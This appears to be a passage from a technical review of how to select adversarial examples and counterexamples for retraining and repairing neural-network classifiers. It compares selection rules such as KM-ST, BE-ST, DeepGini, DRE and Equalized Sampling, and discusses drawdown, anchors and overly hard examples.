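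Leung and Pavone also used 32 human demonstrations, all of which met the requirement, and penalized the controller for departing from them. Without this penalty, the controller learned to pass only to the right of the obstacle, so it could not reach the required region when that region was on the left. It learned to pass on either side once the penalty was added. Examples that met the requirement clearly helped here, but they showed the controller what to do, which is more information than an input the network already handles would normally provide.

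More rounds of searching and retraining raised the robustness scores. After five rounds, the controller met the requirement in 91 of 100 random trials. When it could also adjust itself during runs that it predicted would fail, it succeeded in all 100. Leung and Pavone varied the number of rounds but did not train one controller on violating cases alone and another on fresh samples alone, so their results don't show how much each part of the mixture contributed.

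## Should the retraining set mix strong and weak adversarial examples?

Mixing strong and weak adversarial examples has worked better than keeping the examples about which the network is least certain, but not clearly better than choosing examples at random. The 2021 study that proposed the mixture didn't test random selection, and when later researchers did, it performed about as well as the mixture.

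One photograph can yield hundreds of adversarial examples, from weak ones that barely cross the decision boundary to strong ones that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A search that stops early tends to produce weaker examples. Jingyi Wang and colleagues argued in *RobOT* that engineers should measure how far each search has progressed and use that measure to choose the retraining set.

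### How first-order loss measures an attack's progress

Suppose an attack has turned an original picture $x_0$ into $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$. For a short move from $x$ to another picture $z$, the loss rises by about $\langle z-x,\, g\rangle$, which multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. First-order loss is the largest rise that this estimate predicts inside the permitted region:

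$$c(x) = \max_{\lVert z-x_0\rVert \le \varepsilon} \langle z-x,\, g\rangle .$$

The move $z-x$ equals $(z-x_0)-(x-x_0)$, and the second part is fixed because the attack has already made that change. Only $\langle z-x_0,\, g\rangle$ is left to maximize. If each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in its uphill direction, so

$$c(x) = \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x-x_0,\, g\rangle ,$$

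where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the slopes' absolute sizes. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance from $x_0$ instead, the best choice moves $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, and

$$c(x) = \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2 - \langle x-x_0,\, g\rangle ,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_2$ is the gradient's length.

Jingyi Wang and colleagues give the correct per-pixel formula, but their straight-line formula, $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, omits the term for the distance already moved. The region is centred on $x_0$, so $z$ and $x$ can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, and there may be no room to move from $x$ in some directions. Their proof instead assumes that $z$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

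A made-up example with a single input shows the difference. The original input is 0, the attack can move it by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss at $x$ is $\ln(1+e^{6x-4})$. With two labels, the network misclassifies the input when the loss exceeds 0.69, which happens when $x$ is above two thirds.

| Altered input | Loss | Full first-order loss | Formula without the last term |
|---|---|---|---|
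| −1 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.48 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0 | 5.28 |

The strongest attack is at 1, where the search has reached the edge of the region and can't climb any further. The full expression correctly gives it a value of zero. The shortened formula gives it the largest value in the table, and so would rank it as the least finished attack.

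Even the full expression is almost zero at −1, where the loss is lowest, because the network is confident and correct there and the slope is nearly flat. A small value therefore means only that moving would raise the loss very little, judging by the slope. That is true at the highest point in the region, but also on a flat stretch or at a minor peak. Jingyi Wang and colleagues treat a smaller value as a sign of a higher loss, which an engineer should confirm by checking the loss itself.

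For attacks on the same network, their measurements support the idea. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes a picture in one step, while their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) took ten. On CIFAR-10, the PGD examples had much smaller first-order losses than the FGSM examples, as expected from a search with more steps.

First-order loss can rank attacks on one network, but comparing its values before and after retraining is risky. The team attacked an original network and two retrained, more robust versions of it. The most robust network had the smallest first-order losses, which they attribute to its flatter loss. A small value here reflects a network that is hard to attack rather than an especially damaging attack.

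### Two ways to make the mixture

The K-multisection strategy (KM-ST) works as follows:

1. Calculate the first-order loss of every candidate.
2. Divide the range from the smallest value to the largest into $k$ bands of equal width.
3. For a budget of $n$ examples, choose $n/k$ at random from each band.

The bands have equal widths but can hold very different numbers of candidates. Suppose the lowest of five bands holds 900 candidates and the highest holds 20. With a budget of 50, KM-ST takes ten from each band, so a candidate in the lowest band has about a 1% chance of selection and one in the highest has a 50% chance. The published procedure includes no rule for bands that hold too few candidates.

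KM-ST is a kind of diverse selection, but it selects examples that are spread out on only one number. Ten examples from ten different bands could all be altered versions of the same photograph, because KM-ST doesn't compare the pictures.

The bi-end strategy (BE-ST) sorts the candidates by first-order loss and takes half the budget from each end. It is meant to combine strong attacks (small values) with weak ones (large values).

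Calling the examples with large first-order losses "weak" is slightly misleading. When Jingyi Wang and colleagues plotted the losses of the selected examples, BE-ST's choices tended to have high losses, KM-ST's were spread evenly, and DeepGini's tended to be low. This is probably because cross-entropy usually has a steep slope where the network is wrong, so an unfinished attack can already have a large loss. In the example above, the input at 0.9 has both the second-highest loss and the second-largest first-order loss. BE-ST therefore mixes finished and unfinished attacks, but the unfinished ones aren't necessarily mild failures.

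### The 2021 retraining experiments

Jingyi Wang and colleagues tested the two rules on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used LeNet-5, a small network, for the first three datasets and the deeper ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. One candidate pool combined images from FGSM and PGD attacks. Three others came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT, programs that alter pictures to increase neuron coverage.

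KM-ST, BE-ST or DeepGini selected between 1% and 10% of the candidates in each pool, and the network was then retrained for another 10 passes through the data, or 40 on CIFAR-10. Robustness was measured as accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images, half made with FGSM and half with PGD.

KM-ST and BE-ST improved robustness more than DeepGini did in all but one case. Their average gains were 30% to 85% larger than DeepGini's, depending on the pool. For example, if DeepGini raised robust accuracy by 40 points, a 30% larger gain would be 52 points.

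In a harder test, the team took networks retrained on selected FGSM and PGD examples and tested them on a different kind of failure, images made by the three coverage-guided programs. The table gives the average accuracy over the four datasets.

| Program that made the test pictures | BE-ST | KM-ST | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 50.01% | 46.75% | 37.01% |
| DLFuzz | 41.41% | 39.80% | 31.85% |
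| ADAPT | 45.31% | 42.54% | 33.36% |

BE-ST had the highest average each time. It led by 2 to 7 points on three of the four datasets, but KM-ST led by 1 to 3 points on SVHN for all three programs.

Accuracy on these unfamiliar failures was still much lower than on the FGSM and PGD images. Jingyi Wang and colleagues conclude that a retraining set made only from standard attacks isn't varied enough. KM-ST and BE-ST vary how far each attack has progressed, but every example in that experiment came from FGSM or PGD. Adding other kinds of image changes might have helped more than adjusting the mix of strong and weak examples.

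Retraining reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. After the team added 10% of the FGSM and PGD pool, this accuracy fell by 1.71 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on the other datasets.

They also built a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs to find failures, based on the same idea. It nudges a picture towards a different label and a higher first-order loss. It keeps a failure if the first-order loss is the highest so far or falls below a tiny threshold. They ran this fuzzer and ADAPT for 5, 10 and 20 minutes each and retrained on what each one found.

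After 20 minutes, the new fuzzer had produced an average of about 13,700 test cases, fewer than ADAPT's 17,900. Retraining on the new fuzzer's cases raised robustness by 51 points, compared with 34 for ADAPT's. Much of that lead comes from Fashion-MNIST, where the gains were 69 and 27 points. On the other three datasets, the average lead was about 9 points. The experiment supports generating fewer, better-chosen failures, but it provides little evidence about the mixture because the paper doesn't report how many failures came from each end of the range.

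### Two gaps in the evidence

BE-ST combines finished and unfinished attacks, but Jingyi Wang and colleagues didn't train a network on either kind alone, or on only the highest-loss examples. BE-ST's examples had higher losses than DeepGini's, so its better results could come entirely from severe failures, not the mixture. Comparing BE-ST with a high-loss set of the same size would have helped settle this.

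It is also unclear whether the team made new attacks against each retrained network. Their definition of robustness requires this, because it measures a network's accuracy on attacks made against that network. But their description of the experiments mentions one set of 20,000 adversarial pictures for each dataset, which suggests that they made the attacks once and reused them. Their later critics read it that way too. The team did attack every retrained network in the experiment that compared first-order losses across networks, but reported only the losses.

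The difference matters because retraining changes the network's gradients. An image that PGD altered to fool the original network may not fool the retrained one, even when a new search around the same photograph finds an image that does. If the test set was fixed, the reported average gain of 67% mostly measures resistance to attacks made for the original network. The comparison between selection rules may still hold, since every rule faced the same test. But the size of the gain would be a poor guide to how the retrained network would do against an attacker who could study it.

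### Random selection does about as well

*QuoTe* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method in *RobOT* to tabular data and to fairness as well as robustness. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers. The new experiments included random selection, which did surprisingly well and in some cases came close to KM-ST. This result is useful evidence because the team had an interest in showing that KM-ST was better.

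In their 2024 study of context-aware fuzzing, Haipeng Wang and colleagues, an unrelated team, also found that KM-ST and random selection improved robustness by similar amounts when choosing from the same pool of adversarial examples. They used Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. KM-ST was generally better than BE-ST, whereas BE-ST had been better on three of the four datasets in the 2021 study.

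One possible explanation is that their version of KM-ST differs from the 2021 procedure. They describe dividing the sorted list of candidates into equal parts, whereas the 2021 procedure divides the range of values into equal bands. If every part holds the same number of candidates, every candidate has the same chance of selection, so the rule selects almost at random. But they adapted the original team's code, so the difference may exist only in the description.

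DeepGini also did no better than random selection in their experiments. They argue that its rationale no longer applies once every candidate is a known failure, because a high score gives no reason to prefer one to another. This makes DeepGini a weak baseline for KM-ST and BE-ST, so outperforming it is only modest evidence for mixing.

### Keeping the most stable mistakes from every picture

Haipeng Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure of strength, contextual confidence. To calculate it, the engineer makes several slightly altered copies of an adversarial example, runs the network on each and averages the probability it gives to the original wrong label. In their illustration, the network gives two adversarial examples identical probabilities. The probability of the wrong label is 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 for the copies of one, an average of 0.57, and averages 0.82 for the copies of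 the other.

An example with a low average is a fragile mistake that a tiny change can remove, while one with a high average sits inside a larger region of wrong answers. Both would get the same DeepGini score in the illustration. An attack that stops at the smallest change that alters the label tends to produce fragile mistakes, so searching for minimal changes may not be the best way to collect training examples.

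The selection rule takes the example with the highest contextual confidence from each original picture, then the second-highest from each, and so on until the budget runs out. Suppose picture A has examples scoring 0.9 and 0.8, picture B has one at 0.7 and picture C has one at 0.5. With a budget of three, a plain ranking would take both examples from A and the one from B, while this rule takes one from each picture. The rule combines worst-case selection within each picture with an even spread across pictures.

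In relative terms, retraining on these examples improved robustness by 11–18% more than random selection did, 12–18% more than KM-ST, 17–39% more than BE-ST and 40–45% more than DeepGini. If random selection added 40 points, these examples would add between 44 and 47. That improvement is modest, but the baseline is stronger than the one used in 2021. These examples differ from randomly selected ones both in strength and in how evenly they cover the original pictures, so either difference could be responsible.

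Clover, a fuzzer from the same team, also uses contextual confidence. When Clover attacks a picture of a cat that the network can mistake for a dog, it looks up other cat pictures that the network mistook for dogs. It adds the changes that worked best on those pictures to the current attack, then continues uphill along the gradient. Retraining on Clover's examples produced gains 48–100% larger than retraining on the 2021 fuzzer's examples. Clover's examples also produced a wider variety of wrong labels.

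Clover still did better than the 2021 fuzzer when it used first-order loss instead of contextual confidence, so much of the improvement must come from how Clover generates examples rather than how it scores them. Contextual confidence generally gave even better results.

### Choosing which pictures to attack

An engineer can also select the original pictures first and then attack only those. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied this approach in *Robust Active Learning*, training more than 15,000 networks across four image datasets and six combinations of network and dataset. In each round, a selection rule picks unlabelled pictures, people label them, and PGD alters every one. The network then trains on the altered versions, including those it still classifies correctly, so the training set can contain satisfying examples as well as counterexamples.

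They compared ten selection rules with random selection. Most of the rules favour uncertain pictures, but one, which they call Core-set, is a form of farthest-first selection. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that researchers use as a demanding standard. The table gives robust accuracy after the last round.

| Dataset and network | DeepGini | Farthest-first | Random | DRE |
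|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 51.2% | 53.8% | 63.9% | 67.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.1% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 33.8% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 23.3% | 23.7% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 32.7% | 34.1% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 31.8% | 34.5% | 36.8% | 37.9% |

The last column shows a rule that Guo and colleagues designed after seeing the other results. Random selection beat all ten existing rules on all six networks. Farthest-first selection gave higher clean accuracy than random selection on five networks, but lower robust accuracy on all six. Spreading examples as far apart as possible is therefore not a safe default, at least for choosing which pictures to attack.

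Guo and colleagues suspected that the rules failed because they chose unrepresentative pictures, so they measured how much the selected pictures differed from the whole pool in entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty. On SVHN, larger differences correlated with lower robustness, at −0.65 on average over the rounds. However, each correlation uses only 11 rules. Random selection may account for much of the pattern, because it is the most robust and, by design, among the least biased.

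The paper's own rule, density-based robust sampling with entropy (DRE), selects a set whose entropy distribution matches the pool's. It sorts the pictures into 50 bands by entropy and samples from each band in proportion to the number of pictures in it. KM-ST instead takes equal numbers from every band. If three bands hold 900, 60 and 40 pictures and the budget is 100, DRE takes 90, 6 and 4, while KM-ST would take about 33 from each.

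DRE beat random selection by 1.1 to 3.8 points on five of the six networks and was 0.4 points behind on the sixth. Since random selection already matches the pool on average, DRE mainly removes the chance variation between samples. A gain of nearly 4 points from such a small change is surprising, and each result is an average of only three runs.

Guo and colleagues also tested DRE for retraining networks that were already trained. They selected between 1% and 10% of a set of test pictures, attacked them and added the results to the training data. They report that DRE gave up to 8.21 points more robustness than other selection rules. The largest gap was on Fashion-MNIST with 4% of the pictures, where robust accuracy was 36.64% with DRE and 28.43% with random selection. The network started at 34.06%, so DRE raised its robust accuracy by 2.6 points, and most of the gap comes from the 5.6 points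 lost with random selection.

This experiment is harder to interpret because the text describes the starting networks as ordinarily trained, but the baseline in the results is an adversarially trained network. The two ResNet variants also have identical robustness figures under every selection rule, which looks like a copying error. Excluding the duplicated column and Fashion-MNIST, DRE beat random selection by 0.1 to 1.8 points at the same 4% budget.

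## Why can failures drawn from a few inputs damage performance elsewhere?

A network uses the same weights for every input, so retraining it on altered copies of a few pictures can correct it on those copies but make it wrong on thousands of others. In one experiment in *FuzzInsight*, a classifier retrained this way lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures, while a network retrained on failures from nearly every available picture lost none. Lack of variety is a likely reason for the damage, but other weaknesses in the experiment make the comparison less conclusive than it looks.

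### How one correction breaks another answer

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. For an input $x$ of zero or more, its output is

$$-x + \max(0,\; wx - 1),$$

where the weight $w$ starts at 1. The second term is zero until $x$ reaches $1/w$, and then it rises.

Suppose the output must be at least 0 at $x = 1.5$ and at most −0.4 at $x = 0.75$.

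| Weight $w$ | Output at 1.5 | Output at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | −1 (fails) | −0.75 (passes) |
| 2 | 0.5 (passes) | −0.25 (fails) |
| 1.7 | 0.05 (passes) | −0.475 (passes) |

Raising $w$ to 2 repairs the failure at 1.5, but it also lowers the input at which the second term switches on, from 1 to 0.5, and this changes the answer at 0.75. Any weight from about 1.67 to 1.8 meets both requirements, but an engineer who retrains only on the failure at 1.5 has no reason to prefer 1.7 to 2.

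The same thing happens in large networks, spread over millions of weights. If one training step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss on example $a$, the loss on another example $b$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_a, \nabla L_b\rangle .$$

A step that lowers the loss on $a$ also lowers it on $b$ when the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises it on $b$ when they point in opposing directions. Fifty near-copies of one picture have nearly the same gradient, so training on them keeps moving the weights in much the same direction. If that direction raises the loss on other pictures, nothing in the set corrects it. A set drawn from many pictures offers some protection, because if a step raises the loss on one of them, later steps reduce it.

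### Drawdown and generalization

Sotoudeh and Thakur measure a repair's damage by drawdown, the fall in accuracy on inputs unlike those in the repair set. They measure its benefit by generalization, the rise in accuracy on inputs that resemble the repair set but aren't in it. If retraining on some foggy digits raises accuracy on other foggy digits from 20% to 60% but lowers it on clear digits from 96% to 91%, generalization is 40 percentage points and drawdown is 5.

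Fine-tuning continues training from the current weights on the new images alone. In one experiment, an image classifier that chose among nine labels was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs, but on only 18.6% of photographs that such networks often get wrong. It was fine-tuned until it got every difficult photograph in the repair set right. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 8 to 10 percentage points when the repair set had 100 difficult photographs, and by 13 to 15 points when it had all 752.

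The network lost accuracy on ordinary photographs even though the difficult photographs were fairly varied, with no common feature, and it already handled almost a fifth of them.

In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the number of starting pictures from 10 to 100. They took clear images of digits, made a foggy version of each, and sampled images with amounts of fog in between. They then fine-tuned a digit classifier on these images with two step sizes. The table gives the results in percentage points.

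| Starting pictures | Images | Drawdown, large steps | Generalization, large steps | Drawdown, small steps | Generalization, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| 25 | 4,314 | 36.5 | 22.4 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| 50 | 8,354 | 85.2 | −8.2 | 4.7 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 16,024 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

More starting pictures generally brought less damage and more benefit, except that with 50 starting pictures and large steps, training never settled and eventually timed out. The total number of images grew in proportion to the number of starting pictures, so we can't tell from the table whether variety or quantity helped. Step size mattered even more. With ten starting pictures, making the steps one fifth as large cut drawdown from 56 points to 8.

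Drawdown is a net figure, so it can hide damage when a repair breaks some answers and fixes others. *RepTran* (2026), a method for repairing transformers, therefore uses the break rate, the share of originally correct inputs that the repaired network gets wrong. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) counts broken answers in a similar way in its comparison of 16 repair methods on five image datasets. On ImageNet, one method broke the answers for 3.51% of all test images, but overall accuracy rose slightly because the method fixed slightly more answers than it broke.

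### Three ways of choosing which pictures to alter

*FuzzInsight* tests what happens when failures come from few or many starting pictures. It uses MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB (German traffic signs), and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Each run starts with every test picture the network classified correctly, from 7,400 pictures on CIFAR-100 to 24,166 on SVHN.

A program picked one of these pictures and altered it, for example by changing the brightness or adding blur, fog or rain. If the network misclassified the altered picture, the program saved it as a failure. If the network was still right but the altered picture increased coverage, the program queued it for further changes. Every run lasted 15,000 iterations. Seven coverage measures and three rules for picking the next picture made 21 combinations for each dataset, or 84 across all datasets.

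The three rules were:

- TensorFuzz picks at random from a shortlist of six, made up of the five newest pictures in the queue and one drawn from the whole queue. The newest pictures are usually altered copies of ones it has just used, so the search tends to stay with a few originals.
- The rule that *FuzzInsight* takes from *DeepHunter* (2018) lowers a picture's chance of selection each time the program alters it. It counts every altered copy separately, so an original with many copies can still take up much of the search.
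- Equalized Sampling, which *FuzzInsight* introduces, counts the alterations of an original and all its copies together. Once the count passes 100, the program skips that original. Changing this limit to anything between 50 and 250 made almost no difference.

On average over the four datasets, 77.58% of the starting pictures yielded at least one failure with Equalized Sampling, 64.61% with DeepHunter and 6.99% with TensorFuzz.

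The researchers then retrained the networks on the generated failures alone, without any original training data. They tested them on failures generated with other coverage measures and on the unaltered test pictures. The differences were largest on CIFAR-100. (The DeepHunter share in the table follows from its average and its figures for the other three datasets.)

| Rule | Starting pictures that yielded failures | Gain on held-out failures | Change in clean accuracy |
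|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized Sampling | 99.4% | 84.05 points | +3.42 points |
| DeepHunter | about 82% | 77.40 points | worse than Equalized Sampling |
| TensorFuzz | 10.3% | 23.95 points | −42.77 points |

Retraining on the TensorFuzz failures reduced the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74% to about 31%. The average loss across all four datasets was 21.05 points, so the other three lost about 14 points on average.

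The gains from DeepHunter and Equalized Sampling were much closer. On SVHN, DeepHunter gained slightly more on held-out failures. Variety could still explain this exception, because the two rules drew failures from almost the same share of the SVHN pictures, 48.10% and 48.82%. On the traffic signs, the gains were also close, even though the shares were 65% and 83%. Increasing the share from a few per cent to about half seems to matter a great deal, and increasing it further seems to matter less, except perhaps on a task with many classes such as CIFAR-100.

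All seven coverage measures led to similar gains, so an engineer using this kind of search would benefit more from working on which pictures to alter than on how to measure coverage.

### Was lack of variety the cause?

The three rules ran for the same number of iterations, but *FuzzInsight* doesn't report how many failures each rule produced, only a total for each dataset, such as 923,289 for CIFAR-100. If TensorFuzz found far fewer failures, its smaller gain could come partly from having less data. A small set is also easier to memorize, which could explain some of the lost clean accuracy. The results are therefore good evidence that the TensorFuzz failures made a bad retraining set, but weaker evidence that their lack of variety was the reason. The cause of the 6.65-point gap between Equalized Sampling and DeepHunter is especially uncertain, since a modest difference in the number of failures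 might produce it.

A fairer test would compare two sets of, say, 7,000 failures with the same mix of labels, one drawn from 700 starting pictures and the other from 7,000. TensorFuzz used about 760 starting pictures on CIFAR-100, fewer than eight per class on average, so some classes may have had very few examples. Retraining on so few examples of a class can make a network stop recognizing it, and balancing the labels might prevent this without adding any other variety.

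The clean-accuracy measurement also favours the rules that use more pictures. The starting pictures came from the original test set, which *FuzzInsight* describes as independent because the networks didn't train on it. With Equalized Sampling on CIFAR-100, the retraining data contained an altered, correctly labelled copy of nearly every test picture that the network had originally got right. The 3.42-point gain may therefore not carry over to new photographs. You and colleagues warn that repairing a network with test data can make the results unreliable, and set aside separate images for repair.

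TensorFuzz got much less of this help, so the overlap probably widens the gap between the rules. But the overlap can't explain the TensorFuzz network's 43-point loss, which is real damage whatever its causes.

The held-out failures have a similar problem. All the coverage measures started from the same photographs, so a held-out failure could be a blurred version of a photograph whose foggy version was in the retraining set. The gain of 84 points shows that the network handled new alterations of familiar photographs, which is easier than handling alterations of entirely new ones.

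Finally, every network in the comparison was trained on failures alone. A foggy photograph with its correct label still carries information about the clear one, so failures from nearly every starting picture can partly replace the missing original data, and much better than failures from a tenth of the pictures can. The TensorFuzz failures might have done far less harm if mixed with the original training set.

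### Keeping the original data

When a network trains on old and new examples together, the loss increases if its answers to the old ones get worse. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) tested different mixtures of recorded and synthetic experience for a robot in a simulated kitchen. On a task that differed from the recordings, the robot succeeded more often as the synthetic share rose to 90%. With synthetic data alone, performance dropped and varied widely between training runs. On a task like the recordings, the ratio made no significant difference. The synthetic examples were not failures, so this is only indirect evidence about retraining on counterexamples, but it suggests that a small amount of original data can be enough.

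Dreossi and colleagues kept the original pictures in the training set when they repeatedly retrained networks on road scenes, and none of the 12 retrained networks lost more than 0.2 points of precision on ordinary scenes. They didn't train a network on the failures alone, so the experiment can't show how much of this stability came from keeping the original pictures.

FSGMix, one of the methods that You and colleagues tested, uses failures only to decide how to alter the training data. It makes two altered copies of every training picture and fine-tunes on the copies and originals together. This raised accuracy on all five datasets, but by less than 0.3% on each. Methods that adjust selected neurons lowered accuracy by about 1% on average. Keeping the data broad looks safer, but such small gains suggest that FSGMix changed the networks little.

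The original training data isn't always available. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that it may be private or lost, and that privacy rules may require a company to delete it. Even when it is available, retraining a large network on all of it can take days or weeks.

An engineer without the original data can limit how much the network changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the weights, one to determine where each term switches on and the other to calculate its value. They change only the second copy. In the small network above, raising $w$ to 2 in the second copy still gives 0.5 at $x = 1.5$, but the term switches on at 1 as before, so the output at 0.75 stays at −0.75. With the switching points fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights in any single layer, so a standard optimization program can find the smallest change to that layer that repairs every listed failure.

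On the difficult photographs, this method kept drawdown between 1.1 and 5.3 points when applied to the layer that gave the lowest drawdown. An engineer would need some ordinary photographs to identify that layer. On the foggy digits, drawdown was between 1.3 and 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with small steps had similar drawdown once there were at least 25 starting pictures, and it generalized better.

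Stopping early also limits the change to the network, but it can leave most of the failures uncorrected. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried fine-tuning one layer with a penalty on large changes, stopping when accuracy on a reserved quarter of the repair set began to fall. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely fell, but the network classified at most 28% of the difficult ones correctly.

### How large a share should the failures have?

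A model with one parameter shows what the share controls. Suppose the loss on the old examples is $\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on the new ones is $(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. If the new examples make up a share $s$ of the training set, the average loss is

$$(1-s)\,\theta^2 + s\,(\theta-1)^2 ,$$

and the lowest point is at $\theta = s$. With a share of 10%, the old loss is 0.01 and the new loss is 0.81. With equal shares, both are 0.25. With new examples alone, the old loss rises to 1.

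A large network has many parameters, and some settings of them may suit both the old and the new examples. Even a small share of old data can then steer training away from settings that suit only the new examples. This may be why the kitchen robot did well with 90% synthetic data and worse with 100%.

Experiments with other data don't point to one safe ratio. *CREST* (2023) generated altered versions of film reviews and added them to a training set. Adding 4% of the original set's size improved accuracy on all the test datasets. At 85%, accuracy began to fall on datasets that differed from the training data. But when *CREST* added generated versions of the whole training set, accuracy rose again. *CREST* attributes this to having used separate validation data to tune the weight of the new examples in the loss. The weight can therefore matter as much as the number of examples, since halving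 each new example's weight has much the same effect on the average loss as adding half as many.

The best share of counterexamples can change between rounds. In the first round of the road-scene experiment, the largest share had no clear advantage. In the second round, counterexamples equal to 50% of the training set were clearly better, with 82% precision on that round's held-out failures compared with 72% to 76% for the smaller shares. An engineer can tune the share by checking both drawdown and generalization on pictures that weren't used to generate the failures.

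### Satisfying examples as anchors

An engineer can also add inputs that the network already handles, to preserve its existing answers. Such an input helps only if the repair would otherwise make the network fail on it. In the small network, adding the input at 0.75 to the repair set rules out $w = 2$ and leaves only weights between 1.67 and 1.8. Adding a satisfying example at 0.25 would not have helped, because the output there is −0.25 for both $w = 1$ and $w = 2$.

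Nobody knows in advance which answers a repair will break, which is a reason to spread anchors widely. Another option is to retrain once, find the inputs that the network got right before but now gets wrong, and add them to the next round of training.

Engineers already use anchors in industry. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts car images into seven classes, trained on data collected by Fujitsu. The repair tool received failures of a particular kind, such as partly hidden cars, along with training images that the network classified correctly. Even with these anchors, the engineers had to search by hand for settings that repaired the failures without breaking other answers.

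Other results also show that discouraging damage does not always prevent it. Editable Training adds a term to the loss to limit the harm that a correction does elsewhere. In tests by You and colleagues, it still reduced accuracy by more than 10% on three of the five datasets.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found an even clearer case when they repaired one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The original network was wrong on only three points in the fine-tuning set, so nearly all of the set were satisfying examples. After fine-tuning, the network was wrong on 181 points in that set. It also got wrong 650 of 5,466 other points that it had previously got right.

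Their own method makes every listed point a hard constraint, as Boetius and colleagues do in their repair loop. It broke none of the 5,466 points and corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar counterexamples, slightly fewer than the 5,250 that fine-tuning corrected. But it succeeded only when it changed the last layer, and for every other layer it found that no change could satisfy all the constraints. Strict anchors can conflict with a repair in the small network too. Lowering the limit at 0.75 from −0.4 to −0.55 requires $w$ to be at most 1.6, but the repair at 1.5 requires $w$ to be at least 1.67.

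## Can an example be too hard to learn from?

An example can be too hard to learn from, at least in adversarial training. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing more than about a fifth started to lower robust accuracy, so difficult images that are not among the very hardest are still worth keeping.

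An example can be hard because the attack was strong or because the original picture was difficult. The engineer can use a weaker attack in the first case, and drop the picture or give it less weight in the second.

### Why the strongest attack can make a poor example

A strong attack can push a picture of a cat well past the decision boundary, into the region the network classifies as dogs, and an attack on a dog can do the reverse. Training then has to separate cats and dogs that have swapped places. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this cross-over mixture. They plotted the output of one internal layer of a small network for two CIFAR-10 classes, reduced to two dimensions. Unaltered pictures formed two separate groups. A 20-step PGD attack mixed the groups heavily, while an attack that stopped as soon as the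 network's prediction changed mixed them much less. The overlap is in the network's representation and not necessarily in the pictures, so further training might separate the classes again.

A network may also lack the capacity to fit strong examples. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), by several of the same researchers, points out that fitting the whole region around each picture takes far more capacity than fitting the picture alone. ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 can fit all of CIFAR-10's unaltered training pictures, but after 100 epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial training, they still made many mistakes on the altered versions. Much larger networks reduced this error only slightly, and allowing larger pixel changes raised it a lot. Training time may be as much of a limit as network size, because according to the paper, long enough training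 can bring the error close to zero.

An attack can change what a picture shows. If it turns a handwritten 3 into something people read as an 8, training the network to label it a 3 teaches it a mistake. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) used large visual changes that could do this, so people checked whether each altered picture still showed the original class. As an alternative, the paper describes limiting the size of the changes and accepting a few wrong labels.

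Human judgement is not a perfect check either. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that adversarial changes could lead people with little time to choose the wrong class even when the right one was available, but a hurried mistake doesn't mean that the true class has changed. It helps to show people the unaltered picture too. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team classified both versions of 2,629 pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled a leading network. If people misread both versions, the original was probably unclear, but if they misread only the altered one, the attack is the more likely cause.

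Some labels are wrong before any attack. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that some of the hardest pictures in CIFAR-10 and SVHN were ambiguous or mislabelled. Worst-case selection is especially likely to pick these. Suppose a truck is labelled as a ship, and the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.02. The loss is 3.9. If the network misclassifies a correctly labelled picture, giving the correct label a probability of 0.10, the loss is only 2.3. Ranking by loss therefore puts the mislabelled truck first, and the better the network is at recognizing trucks, the higher the truck ranks.

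### Stopping the attack once the label changes

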